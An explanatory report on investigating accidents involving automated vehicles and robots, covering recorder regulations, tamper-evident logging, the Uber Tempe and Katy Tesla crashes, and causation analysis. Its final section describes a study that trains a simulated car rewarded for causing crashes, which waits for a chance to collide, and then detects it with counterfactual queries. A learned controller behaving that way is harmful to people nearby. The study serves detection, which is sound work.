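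Regulation 185 cannot enter into force before 30 January 2027. In a treaty notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do, and otherwise takes effect at the end of that period. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would probably enter into force in about a month, which was wrong for Regulation 185.

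The global regulation has no such date, because each country decides what to do with it. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains that countries are expected to start incorporating an established text into national law or to notify the forum in writing why they can't. The United States will almost certainly not adopt the text, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, and the chapters it has proposed include one on data capture.

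Both texts require a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which stores when the automated system was in control and data about safety-related events. In UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document*, the recorder makes a time-stamped entry whenever someone switches an automated feature on or off, the vehicle leaves the conditions the system was designed for, or the system falls back to a safer state. When a triggering event such as a collision occurs, it also stores time series (repeated measurements) of the vehicle's motion and information from its sensors.

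Even the short entries can show whether the ADS or the person on board was driving. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research laboratory TRL, also lists collisions, severe system failures and unexpected hand-overs among the flagged events. TRL writes that if the entries show the ADS was in control, the manufacturer or other authorised company would be legally liable in Great Britain, not the person on board. With an EDR alone, the two sides could still dispute who was driving.

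Images are the most useful addition for explaining software. The draft sent to the forum in March left open whether recorders had to store them. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a correction from April, made images mandatory from seven seconds before the triggering event to seven seconds after it, and UNECE proposed the same correction to the global text. According to UNECE, an amendment in May removed the remaining brackets from the relevant paragraphs of Annex 8 and inserted the word "Mandatory". UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* confirms that the final June version of Regulation 185 included changes to the recording specifications.

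Images are much more informative when recorded with a list of what the software detected. In February the recorder group approved definitions for "detected objects" and for the precision of the recorded data. In a modular system, an investigator can compare the list with the images to tell a perception failure from a planning failure. A system trained end to end may produce no such list, or may produce one that the part of the network controlling the steering doesn't use. In the second case, a pedestrian's presence on the list would prove little about why the car kept going.

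Fourteen seconds is also a short time. A paper from Britain's transport ministry to the recorder group describes a collision that the American NTSB investigated. The car gave its driver a first alert for five seconds, a second for eight, and then a third. A recording that began seven seconds before impact would have missed the entire first alert. Time-stamped entries can fill some of that gap if the recorder logs alerts.

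Much also depends on what triggers a recording. The group has not settled whether near misses should start one, and moved the question to a second phase of work. If a robot or car nearly hits someone ten times before it does, recordings of the near misses would be among the best evidence, because they show occasions when it avoided a collision. But a trigger that is too sensitive fills the memory with recordings of harmless braking. *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), from OICA and CLEPA, the trade associations of vehicle makers and parts suppliers, argues that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for lorries and an unreliable sign of a crash. It favours triggering on a detected collision instead. The associations' members would also have less to store under this proposal, but the technical point seems fair.

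Recorded data is of little use if only the manufacturer can read it. According to Sidley, the draft global text requires standard output formats, protection against manipulation, and information from the manufacturer on how to interpret the data. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* allows storage on or off the vehicle, but the data must be retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard. The vehicle's display must also show when someone switched the automated feature on or off, subject to data protection limits on who can see the exact times.

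China has its own mandatory standard for these recorders, GB 44497-2024, which took effect on 1 January 2026, while Regulation 185 is still in its objection period. China's representative told UNECE's working party in January that the country's regulation on automated driving builds on the global draft with additional and more detailed provisions. A manufacturer that sells in both China and Europe may therefore need more than one recorder design.

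### Recording duties for machinery in the European Union

Road-vehicle rules do not apply to a robot in a kitchen or factory. The closest thing to a recording law for robots is the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027. Its recording duties are in section 1.2.1 of Annex III, which covers control systems.

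For machinery in general, the control system must keep a tracing log of interventions and of every version of safety software uploaded after the machine went on the market, and retain the log for five years after the upload. Machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy must also record data on the safety-related decision-making of software-based safety systems, and keep it for one year after collection.

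Section 1.1.9 also requires a machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely, make that information easily accessible at all times, and collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not. Where relevant, the regulation also requires an autonomous machine to be able to communicate to its operators what it is going to do and why.

In the kitchen case, the five-year log should show the change from version 4.1 to 4.2 if the update altered safety software. The maker's release notes mentioned only cookware, but that would not settle whether it did. The one-year duty would cover the safety monitor, so an investigator could learn why the arm did not stop. The duty would probably not cover the VLA that swung the arm left, unless the VLA itself performed a safety function. Without those records, the investigator could not learn why the arm swung.

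The duties may not apply to the kitchen robot. The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that already fall under EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. A maker might argue that a robot that fries chicken and talks over the home's wireless network is such an appliance. It might also argue that a network whose weights stay fixed between updates is not "self-evolving". Neither argument is obviously right, but an injured guest could lose months while lawyers dispute them.

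The regulation sets no sampling rate and lists no data elements, so compliant logs could differ enormously in value. Both required logs exist "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a competent national authority makes a reasoned request. The injured person has no right under the regulation to see them, though the EU's AI Act has separate logging duties and courts have other ways to obtain evidence.

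### What a replay needs

The records described so far help an investigator reconstruct what happened. To find out why a learned controller acted as it did, an investigator will often want a replay, which means running the recorded inputs through the same software version to reproduce or vary a decision. This can be difficult. In a paper submitted to the UNECE negotiators in October 2026, Japan listed reproducibility and root-cause analysis after accidents among its concerns about end-to-end driving systems, and proposed working out whether these systems need their own requirements, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs.

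For the kitchen robot, the maker would have to keep at least the following:

- The model weights. Three billion weights at two bytes each take up 6 gigabytes, so it makes sense for the log to hold a short fingerprint of the file while the maker archives the file itself.
- The software version, including the supporting libraries and the type of processor. Processors can round numbers slightly differently, and a tiny difference in one movement changes the next image, which changes the next movement.
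- The calibration, meaning the robot's stored measurements of where its cameras and joints sit. If the head camera's angle is off by one degree, an object a metre away appears about 1.7 centimetres from its true place.
- The random seeds. Some VLAs build every movement from random numbers that the network gradually refines. The seed determines those numbers, and with a different one the arm might have gone right.
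- The delays between components. At half a metre per second, a hand moves 5 centimetres while an image arrives a tenth of a second late. A replay that feeds in each image on time tests a situation that never occurred.
- Any remote commands. A British paper in the same negotiations distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person supplies information while the automated system keeps driving, from remote driving, in which the person takes over. Nobody operated the kitchen robot remotely, but only a log can prove that.

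The maker also needs the owner's exact instruction and any data the controller was still using from a moment earlier. Many VLAs plan several movements at once, so the arm may still have been finishing movements chosen before the guest stepped forward. If so, anyone investigating the swing would need the earlier image the controller used to choose those movements, rather than the image from the moment of the swing.

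Few of these items appear in the ethical black box draft, though a maker could put most of them in the draft's manufacturer-defined fields. A vehicle recorder can also meet the rules on images and triggers without storing enough data to rerun the decision. Weights and calibration files change rarely, and the maker has to save each version only once. Seeds and delays take only a few bytes each and are generally impossible to recover afterwards, so there seems to be little good reason to leave them out.

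### How much storage fourteen seconds takes

Images take up the most storage. *On Road Evaluation Sensing System and Guidance*, from the European car-safety rating programme Euro NCAP, specifies a realistic set of sensors for evaluating cars on the road. The set has four cameras, which record 20 to 30 frames a second, preferably at 720p resolution, and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, with 128 beams and ten rotations a second. A commercial robotaxi carries more sensors, but the amount of data it records can be calculated the same way.

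At 30 frames a second, four cameras produce 4 × 30 × 14 = 1,680 frames in fourteen seconds. A 720p frame has 1,280 × 720 = 921,600 pixels and, at three bytes per pixel, takes up about 2.76 megabytes. The table lists the assumptions about compression and data formats used for the remaining rows. The figure for a compressed still is the frame size from the timing example in the ethical black box draft.

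| Data | Assumptions | Size for 14 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Four cameras, uncompressed | 2.76 megabytes per frame | 4.64 gigabytes |
| Four cameras, compressed stills | 307,200 bytes per frame | 516 megabytes |
| Four cameras, compressed video | 8 megabits a second per camera | 56 megabytes |
| Lidar | 2,048 points per beam per rotation, 16 bytes per point | 587 megabytes |
| Detected objects | 100 objects, 40 bytes each, 10 times a second | 0.56 megabytes |
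| Speed, steering and other signals | 50 signals, 4 bytes each, 100 times a second | 0.28 megabytes |

The total is about 1.1 gigabytes per event with compressed stills and about 5.2 gigabytes with uncompressed images. An ordinary memory card could hold many records of either size. Speed, steering and object lists together take up less than a megabyte, so no maker can plausibly cite storage costs as a reason to omit them.

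These sensors produce about 374 megabytes of uncompressed data a second, or 1.35 terabytes an hour. That is too much to keep all the time, so recorders use triggers. Because a recorder can't predict a crash seven seconds ahead, it has to hold the latest seven seconds in a rolling buffer, about 2.6 gigabytes uncompressed, and copy them to permanent storage when the trigger fires. It then needs power for another seven seconds to record the second half of the window. If the kitchen robot's stop button cut power to the recorder as well as to the arm, that half would be lost, and perhaps the first half too.

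Compression saves a lot of space but can make a replay inaccurate, because a network may respond differently to a compressed image even when a person can't tell it from the original. It is better to save exactly what the network received. Many VLAs first shrink each image, commonly to 224 by 224 pixels, which takes only 150,528 bytes uncompressed. With the kitchen robot's three cameras running at 30 frames a second, fourteen seconds of these inputs would take 190 megabytes, and a 64-gigabyte card would hold more than 300 such recordings. An investigator would still want some larger images, since grease on a lens or steam from a pot may be hard to see at that size.

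### Tampering, privacy and keys

The maker usually designs the recorder and writes its software, may store its data, and has the most to lose from what the data show. A court or an injured guest therefore needs a way to tell whether anyone has altered the log. The checksum in the ethical black box draft is a non-cryptographic hash, a short number computed from the record. It detects accidental damage but not deliberate edits, because anyone who changes the record can compute a new checksum to match. The draft also calls for a 64-bit hash but leaves room for only eight hexadecimal characters, which hold 32 bits.

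A cryptographic hash is a much stronger kind of fingerprint. Changing a single character of the record changes the hash unpredictably, and nobody can feasibly construct a different record with the same hash. In a hash chain, the recorder computes each new hash from the new record and the previous hash together:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is record number i, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. If someone changes record 500 to show that the monitor detected the guest earlier than it did, hash 500 and every hash after it will no longer match. Deleting a record from the middle breaks the chain in the same way.

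But someone who controls the whole log can change record 500 and recompute every later hash, or cut off the last records and leave a shorter chain with no visible fault. Digital signatures are the usual remedy for altered records. The recorder signs its hashes with a private key, ideally one that a secure chip generates and never releases, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. To guard against missing records at the end, the recorder can regularly send its latest hash to an outside body, such as an insurer or a regulator. A hash is only about 32 bytes long and reveals nothing about the kitchen. If the maker later produces a log that ends before the last deposited hash, it will be obvious that records are missing. A recorder that overwrites old data must also keep the hash of the last record it erased, so that the surviving chain still has a starting point.

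A signature proves where a record came from and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is true. A blurred image from a greasy camera can carry a valid signature, and altered logging software can sign false entries with a genuine key, so a recorder needs protection well beyond the log file. ITU (2023), a recommendation from the UN's telecommunications agency on cloud-based vehicle recorders, has separate requirements for secure start-up, logging, communication, access and updates. IEEE (2023), an engineering standard for DSSADs, includes a lock for the diagnostic port, the socket through which a mechanic or an intruder could reach the data.

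Privacy is a reason to record less. A home robot's recordings may show children, visitors and anything left on the kitchen table, and the guest who was burned never agreed to be recorded. Saving only a short window around a triggering event helps, because the robot can discard everything else within seconds. The UN's EDR approach of leaving out times and places would work badly here, because an investigator has to match the log to the update three days earlier and to the moment when the owner pressed the stop button. Encrypting full records and restricting access to them is probably a better compromise than recording less.

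So it matters who holds the key for reading the data, which is separate from the key that signs it. If only the maker holds the reading key, it can look into its customers' homes, and everyone else depends on its cooperation after an accident. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, missing crash data became a separate dispute. If only the owner holds the key, they may lose it, or refuse to use it because the log also shows that nobody passed on the one-metre warning.

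One solution is to split the key among the owner, the maker and an independent body so that any two of them can open the log together. The owner and the independent body could then read it without the maker's consent, and the maker could not read it alone. The guest would still have no share of the key and would have to ask the independent body to act. The maker and the owner could also open the log without the independent body, so the recorder should record every time the log is read.

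## How investigators reconstruct an accident

A machine's complete logs give an investigator only part of the evidence. Winfield and colleagues describe how investigators in aviation, rail and health care combine recorder data with interviews and company documents, usually in teams that call in specialists. The researchers found no established procedure for investigating accidents involving robots that work among people, so whoever investigates the kitchen burn would have to borrow one from those fields.

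### From the scene to a timeline

Investigators first try to preserve the evidence. In the kitchen, they would want someone to photograph the room before the owner mops it, leave the robot switched on but stationary, and disconnect it from the network so that the maker cannot update its software. They would then copy its storage and working memory and record a cryptographic hash of the copy. They would sample the grease on the lens before anyone wipes it off, and ask the maker to keep version 4.2 and anything the robot uploaded. The owner and the guest should give their accounts separately, before either sees the log, because people easily mix what they learn later into their own memories.

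Investigators next convert the times in every record to one clock. Suppose a second guest was filming on a phone. The robot's log records the gripper closing on the pan at 19:42:07.10, and the video shows the same moment at 19:43:31.40, so the phone's clock is 84.30 seconds ahead. The video shows the guest stepping at 19:43:36.10 and the oil spilling at 19:43:36.90, which are 19:42:11.80 and 19:42:12.60 on the robot's clock. If the log records the safety monitor detecting a person at 19:42:12.40, the detection came 0.6 seconds after the step. An alignment error of one second would put the detection before the step or after the spill.

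One shared event is enough to find the offset between two clocks, and a second, such as the press of the stop button, provides a check. Clocks also drift. A drift of 50 parts per million is negligible over a minute but adds up to 13 seconds over the three days since the update. Some software timestamps an entry when it is written rather than when the sensor took the reading, so the investigator has to ask the maker which time the log contains.

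Once the clocks are aligned, the investigator can compare the log with video, physical marks and testimony. The robot uses its calibration file to compute the position of its hand, so a bad calibration shifts every position in the log without leaving any sign of an error. The investigator can check the logged positions against an oil stain on the worktop or the position of the burn on the guest's arm, since neither depends on the calibration. Testimony covers what no sensor recorded, such as whether the owner passed on the one-metre warning.

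Each entry in the timeline needs a source and a note saying whether it was observed or inferred. The motor log can show directly when the arm swung left. "Steam hid the guest" is an inference and should stay out of the timeline until someone has checked the images. For each condition, the investigator then asks whether the burn would have happened without it. Answering that can require formal causal models.

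Investigators make their recommendations last. Winfield and colleagues want these to be practical, achievable and targeted, which rules out advice like "improve safety". A suitable recommendation would be for the maker to lengthen the monitor's stopping distance whenever the gripper holds a hot pan.

### A staged accident with an exoskeleton

Public investigations of robot accidents are rare, so the RoboTIPS project stages accidents to investigate. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) describes a plan for one involving a care robot. An actor would play an 85-year-old woman who had fallen, and two people would find her, one playing a neighbour and the other, a real health-care professional, playing a paramedic. Neither would know the script, because witnesses who had read it would probably not make the ordinary mistakes that investigators have to deal with.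 Investigators from outside the project would then have one day to work out what happened from the testimony and the ethical black box.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a later case, which volunteers acted out at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in February 2024. "Paul" wore the exoskeleton, a powered suit for the arms, to lift boxes onto high warehouse shelves while "Mike" supervised him. Others played a second supervisor, a senior manager, a paramedic and the manufacturer's expert. Two more volunteers, who knew only what type of robot was involved, arrived afterwards to investigate.

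In the story, Paul and Mike argue and scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike accuses Paul of using the suit's extra strength to push him, which Paul denies. Mike goes home. Paul's manager urges him to take a break, but Paul carries on alone without waiting for another supervisor. A box then falls on his face, and the second supervisor finds him unconscious.

The ethical black box recorded twelve values once a second. Four were readings from muscle sensors on Paul's biceps and triceps, and two were the signals that activated the elbow motors. The other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. On the day, an unplanned fault prevented the recorder from capturing any readings from the muscle sensors.

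The investigators inspected the scene and the suit, interviewed everyone, and then read the log. They quickly realised from the interviews that there had been two accidents. The log showed no movement of the suit's arms during the scuffle, so someone with only the log might have cleared Paul of pushing Mike. The investigators thought Paul might not have pushed him, but they had low confidence in their account without the muscle data. A push could also have gone unrecorded, because a shove can begin and end between two readings a second apart, and a person can knock someone over with a shoulder while their elbows stay still.

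The log was much more useful for the second accident. Every value went to zero when Paul fell, which the investigators took as clear evidence that the suit had lost power. This fitted Paul's statement that the suit had stopped responding and kept him from shielding his face. The paramedic had also been unable to move the stiff arm. Without the log, the investigators might well have accepted the senior manager's theory that Paul was upset after the fight and had made a wrong movement. But the log did not show that Paul was working unsupervised, against company rules and his manager's advice.

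The investigators made four recommendations. Co-workers should keep a minimum distance from anyone wearing the suit, and a manager's instruction to stop work should be binding. The manufacturer should make sure the suit cannot freeze under load when the power fails, and add an alarm for failed muscle sensors.

Winfield and colleagues conclude that the recorder was critical to the investigation. This is plausible, but no second team investigated without the recorder for comparison, and the project had chosen a fault that is very easy to see in a log. If a learned controller had swung the arm the wrong way, the sensor and motor readings could have been normal throughout.

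### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, at 9:58 p.m., an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's automated driving system (ADS) had been in control of the car, a modified Volvo, for 19 minutes, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. The main account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document, traces how the software classified Herzberg as the car approached at about 45 mph (72 km/h).

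| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

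The first detection came from radar and the others from lidar. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, every prediction put Herzberg outside the car's path.

The software predicted an object's path from its class and earlier positions, but it stopped using the earlier positions whenever the class changed. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it therefore treated her as stationary. If the new class lasted, it predicted that she would travel along her lane, as a car or bicycle would, although she was walking across the lanes. The software could have predicted her path from her speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

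About 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent, according to Rappler. Uber had designed the software to hold back emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told investigators it added this delay because false alarms could make the car manoeuvre violently. After the delay, the software would brake firmly only if it could avoid the collision within its braking limits. Otherwise it would sound a warning and slow the car gradually. The delay ended about 0.2 seconds before impact.

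The failed predictions probably mattered more than the delay. Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Under these limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph, so it would have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. At that point the software still predicted that Herzberg would travel along the next lane. Braking 1.2 seconds before impact could have made the collision less severe, but could not have stopped the car in time.

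A camera inside the car showed the operator looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone at the start of the trip. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. Streetsblog USA reported that the Arizona test team had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff, and that Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one five months earlier. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo systems available again and changed its own software. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking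 more than four seconds before the impact.

Investigators depended heavily on Uber for data. The company supplied a summary of the events and, at the NTSB's request, a playback of the sensor and vehicle data, from which investigators built their timeline. Uber's chief of staff for the programme and an adviser from Volvo were members of the three-person group that examined the automation. This reliance is a weakness, although much of what Uber handed over is easier to believe because it was damaging to the company.

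### Different answers to the same "why"

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and listed failings by Uber, Arizona and Herzberg as contributing factors. An AcciMap, a type of diagram that the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen devised in the 1990s, arranges such causes by level and uses arrows to show how decisions at one level created conditions at another. For Tempe, the levels might look like this:

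| Level | Why the car hit Herzberg |
|---|---|
| Government | Arizona's oversight of testing was insufficient, and federal guidance gave no means of evaluating an ADS |
| Company | Uber assessed risks poorly and switched off the Volvo's emergency braking |
| Operational management | Uber supervised its operators ineffectively and did little to stop them becoming complacent |
| People at the scene | The operator was looking towards her phone, and Herzberg, who was impaired by drugs, crossed away from a crosswalk |
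| Equipment | The software lost track of Herzberg's movement at each reclassification, then held back braking |

These answers are compatible, but they address different questions. The software explains why the car didn't brake by itself, and the phone explains why the operator didn't brake either. An investigator has to look at the company to explain why a distracted operator was the last safeguard in a car that could not reliably predict a pedestrian's path. The NTSB therefore addressed recommendations to Uber, the state of Arizona, the federal road-safety regulator and an association of state motor vehicle agencies.

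Systemic accident analysis covers methods for finding causes across a whole organisation and its surroundings. Winfield and colleagues describe the widely used Swiss Cheese model, in which every safety defence has holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. MIT engineer Nancy Leveson goes further in her Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which treats safety as a problem of control, so an accident can happen even when every component works as designed. The Tempe crash fits this model well, because Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

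In a STAMP analysis, the investigator diagrams who or what controls each process, what commands they can give, and what feedback they receive. The investigator then looks for commands that were missing, wrong or badly timed, and asks why they made sense to the controller at the time. In Tempe, the operator supervised the software, and the company supervised the operator. The software's design relied on her to take over during the one-second delay, but it warned her only afterward. Anyone who read only the operator's part of the timeline would miss that flaw. The company had a camera pointed at her, yet the NTSB found its oversight of operators ineffective.

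An investigator using these methods can keep adding causes at higher levels almost indefinitely, and two analysts may draw different diagrams from the same evidence. A long list of causes is also not enough for a court to decide how much each party should pay, or for a company to decide which fault to repair first.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for operators who take the blame for accidents "not entirely in their control" (quoted in Winfield et al.). The name comes from the part of a car that protects the people inside, but here the system and its maker are protected at the expense of the nearest human.

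After the Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona prosecutors charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but brought no criminal case against the company. The NTSB also listed her first in its statement of probable cause, although most of its criticism concerned Uber. People find it hard to keep watching a machine that nearly always works without help, and the NTSB called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

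Operators are sometimes at fault. Uber put the operator in the car to handle exactly this situation, and she chose to look at her phone. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, substance impairment and inexperience. If every operator lapse counted as a system failure, operators would have less reason to pay attention, and the public would lose a safeguard.

Both points seem right. The operator deserved some blame, but blaming her does little to prevent the next crash, because another person alone in that seat for hours might well have become distracted too. The useful test is how much control the person had. In the exoskeleton case, Paul chose to work alone, but he could do nothing when the suit froze. The owner of the kitchen robot could have passed on the one-metre warning, but could hardly have stopped the arm in 0.8 seconds.

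### The driver who overrode Full Self-Driving

A crash in Katy, Texas, presents the opposite difficulty, because the data points strongly to the driver and people may stop looking for other causes. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, was on. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system that leaves the driver fully responsible for driving.

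The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary notice of 15 July, confirmed that the driver had engaged FSD. But data from the car showed that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent. Tesla had said the same within days of the crash. In FOX 26's *Tesla official says driver in deadly Katy crash overrode self-driving*, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, added that the pedal stayed down even after the crash.

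Investigators used pedal data to determine whether the driver had overridden the automation. According to KPRC (2026), a Houston television station, county investigators had the driver's consent to download the car's data, including airbag control module records, camera footage, and steering, braking, accelerator and speed data. Tesla separately supplied data to the sheriff's office, and the investigators consulted a specialist in reconstructing Tesla crashes. They found no braking in the final minute before the crash and no sign of a stuck pedal, an interfering floor mat or a mechanical fault.

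The NTSB's notice does not identify who decoded the data. Tesla and the sheriff's office are both parties to the investigation, and the car's records come from equipment that Tesla chose or designed. Security cameras on the street provide a separate check on the car's path and could provide one on its speed, but they cannot show what the driver's foot was doing.

Why he pressed the pedal is still in dispute. Prosecutors have charged him with manslaughter. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) reports that his phone contained searches such as "Tesla FSD too timid" and that he told investigators he had passed out. Doctors found no evidence of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or street drugs. Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash* suggests that he panicked and pressed the wrong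 pedal. A pedal held down after impact doesn't rule out any of these explanations.

The word "overrode" can also mislead. Marquette Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* (2026) points out that in the earlier *Benavides* case, pressing the accelerator overrode Autopilot's speed control but left its automatic steering and emergency braking available. FSD may work differently. According to Electrek's reading of the charging document, FSD kept steering until the driver cancelled a left turn by accelerating. Fortune (2026) went further than the NTSB when it wrote that the finding suggested the software was not to blame.

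As of the July notice, the NTSB was still investigating all aspects of the crash and had not determined a probable cause. The federal road-safety regulator had opened its own special investigation, and the woman's family had sued Tesla and the driver. The NTSB had not yet explained what FSD was still controlling in the last seconds, or whether automatic emergency braking was available and, if so, why it did not stop the car.

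## Testing what the machine would have done otherwise

A counterfactual query is a question about what the machine would have done if a stated condition had been different. Uber answered one when it claimed that its revised software would have braked earlier in Tempe. Investigators need such answers to determine a cause from a timeline of events, and can sometimes get them by running a replay with one input changed.

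### When removing one cause changes nothing

Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, under which a factor caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test fails when more than one factor was enough to cause the harm on its own. Kacianka and Pretschner imagine a collision at a junction between Alice, who is texting, and Bob, who runs a red light. If Alice had put her phone away, Bob would still have run the light and caused the crash. Under the test, Alice's texting is therefore not a cause, although most people would count it as one.

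The kitchen accident could have the same structure. Suppose version 4.2 cut the safety monitor's stopping distance from 60 centimetres to 30, the guest was 45 centimetres from the arm, and steam hid the guest from the camera. Without the update, the monitor would still have missed the guest because of the steam. Without the steam, it would have detected the guest but not stopped the arm, because 45 centimetres was outside the new limit. Under the but-for test, neither the update nor the steam caused the monitor to fail, so the failure is left unexplained.

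The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual cause" for cases like this. It uses a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation showing how each depends on the others. A small one for the kitchen would be:

F = U ∨ S
B = A ∧ F

Here U means that the update shortened the stopping distance, S that steam hid the guest, F that the monitor failed to stop the arm, A that the arm swung left, and B that the guest was burned. The symbol ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". Under the version in Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), a set of factors is an actual cause of the harm if it meets three conditions:

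1. The factors and the harm all occurred.
2. Changing the factors would have prevented the harm, if necessary while holding some other variables at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

Changing U alone leaves F true because of the steam, and changing S alone leaves it true because of the update. Changing both prevents the burn. The update and the steam are therefore each part of a single cause, while the arm's swing is a cause by itself. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call causes are often only parts of causes under this definition.

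Holding other variables fixed matters when a second event would have caused the same harm. Suppose a forklift robot pushes a crate off a ledge onto a worker, and a cleaning robot would otherwise have knocked it off a second later. Under the but-for test, the forklift's push is not a cause, because the crate would have fallen anyway. But the cleaning robot never touched the crate. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and removes the push, the crate stays on the ledge, so the push was a cause.

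Lawyers have their own fix for the but-for test, Richard Wright's NESS test, which counts a factor as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. The steam counts as a cause of the burn because the steam and the swing together were sufficient for it and the swing alone was not. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) showed that a version of this test agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition under conditions that all of Halpern and Pearl's examples meet. He also acknowledged that equations alone are not enough to identify causes, and added a theory of what is normal.

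None of these definitions has been proved correct, and Halpern writes that the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful. The result also depends on who writes the equations. An investigator who leaves out the steam will find that the update was a complete cause by itself, so anyone disputing the finding needs to see the model as well as its output.

### Three simulated cars that caused the same crash

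In *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023), Judson, Elacqua and colleagues built a tool called soid that uses mathematical proof to answer counterfactual questions about a program. They tested it on a simulated crash at a junction. The car under investigation did not have the right of way, but entered while another car was signalling a right turn. The other car went straight on, and the two collided.

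The investigator picks the critical moment from the car's log, here the moment it entered the junction. Each logged value becomes an equation, and together they form one logical statement:

φ = (agent1_pos_x = 1.376) ∧ … ∧ (agent1_signal = RIGHT)

In this statement, agent1 is the other car. To make a counterfactual query, the investigator relaxes one or more of the equations. For example, the signal can take any of three settings, or the position can take any value from 1.0 to 1.5. Another clause excludes what actually happened. The relaxed statement, φ′, therefore describes a set of alternative situations.

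Next, soid works through the car's program with symbols in place of the relaxed values, a technique called symbolic execution. Wherever the program could branch either way, soid follows both branches. This produces a formula, Π, covering every path the program could take in those situations. A solver, which is a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, then handles two kinds of question about a behaviour β, such as staying still:

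- Might the car have done β? The solver looks for at least one set of values that makes φ′ ∧ Π ∧ β true. If it finds one, the investigator gets a concrete example.
- Would the car have done β in every such situation? The solver looks for a counterexample, a set of values that makes φ′ and Π true but β false. If none exists, the answer is yes.

Ordinary testing cannot prove what the car would have done otherwise, because a million test runs could miss the one position in which it behaves differently.

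The researchers trained three versions of the car by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most points. The standard car lost many points for crashing and gained some for speed. The impatient car gained points only for speed and lost none for crashing. The pathological car gained points for crashing. All three entered the junction and caused the same collision.

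Judson and colleagues point out that the standard and pathological cars would have the same verbal explanation. In both cases it would be that going straight was unlikely to cause a crash and would bring the car closer to its goal. An investigator with only that sentence could not tell an ordinary misjudgement from a car that someone had built for insurance fraud. The queries gave these results:

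| Query | Standard | Impatient | Pathological | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the car move? | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4.2 |
| Any signal: would it always have moved? | No | Yes | Yes | 7.7–7.8 |
| Any signal: might it have stayed still? | Yes | No | No | 7.7–7.8 |
| Any signal, range of positions: would it always have moved? | No | Yes | No | 166–220 |
| Any signal, range of positions: might it have stayed still? | Yes | No | Yes | 139–280 |
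| Any signal, third car nearby: would it always have moved? | No | Yes | Yes | 16.5–16.7 |
| Any signal, third car nearby: might it have stayed still? | Yes | No | No | 16.3–16.7 |

The impatient car moves in every situation. The standard car stays still for at least one other signal, so the signal affected its decision. The pathological car ignores the signal but waits when the other car is in certain positions, which is consistent with holding back until it can cause a crash.

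The position query is less precise than the researchers' original question, which was whether the car would have waited if it had arrived first and the other car was not signalling. A standard car should not wait in that case. The position query in the table leaves both the signal and the position open, so the standard car also sometimes stays still, and an investigator needs the signal query as well to distinguish the standard car from the pathological one.

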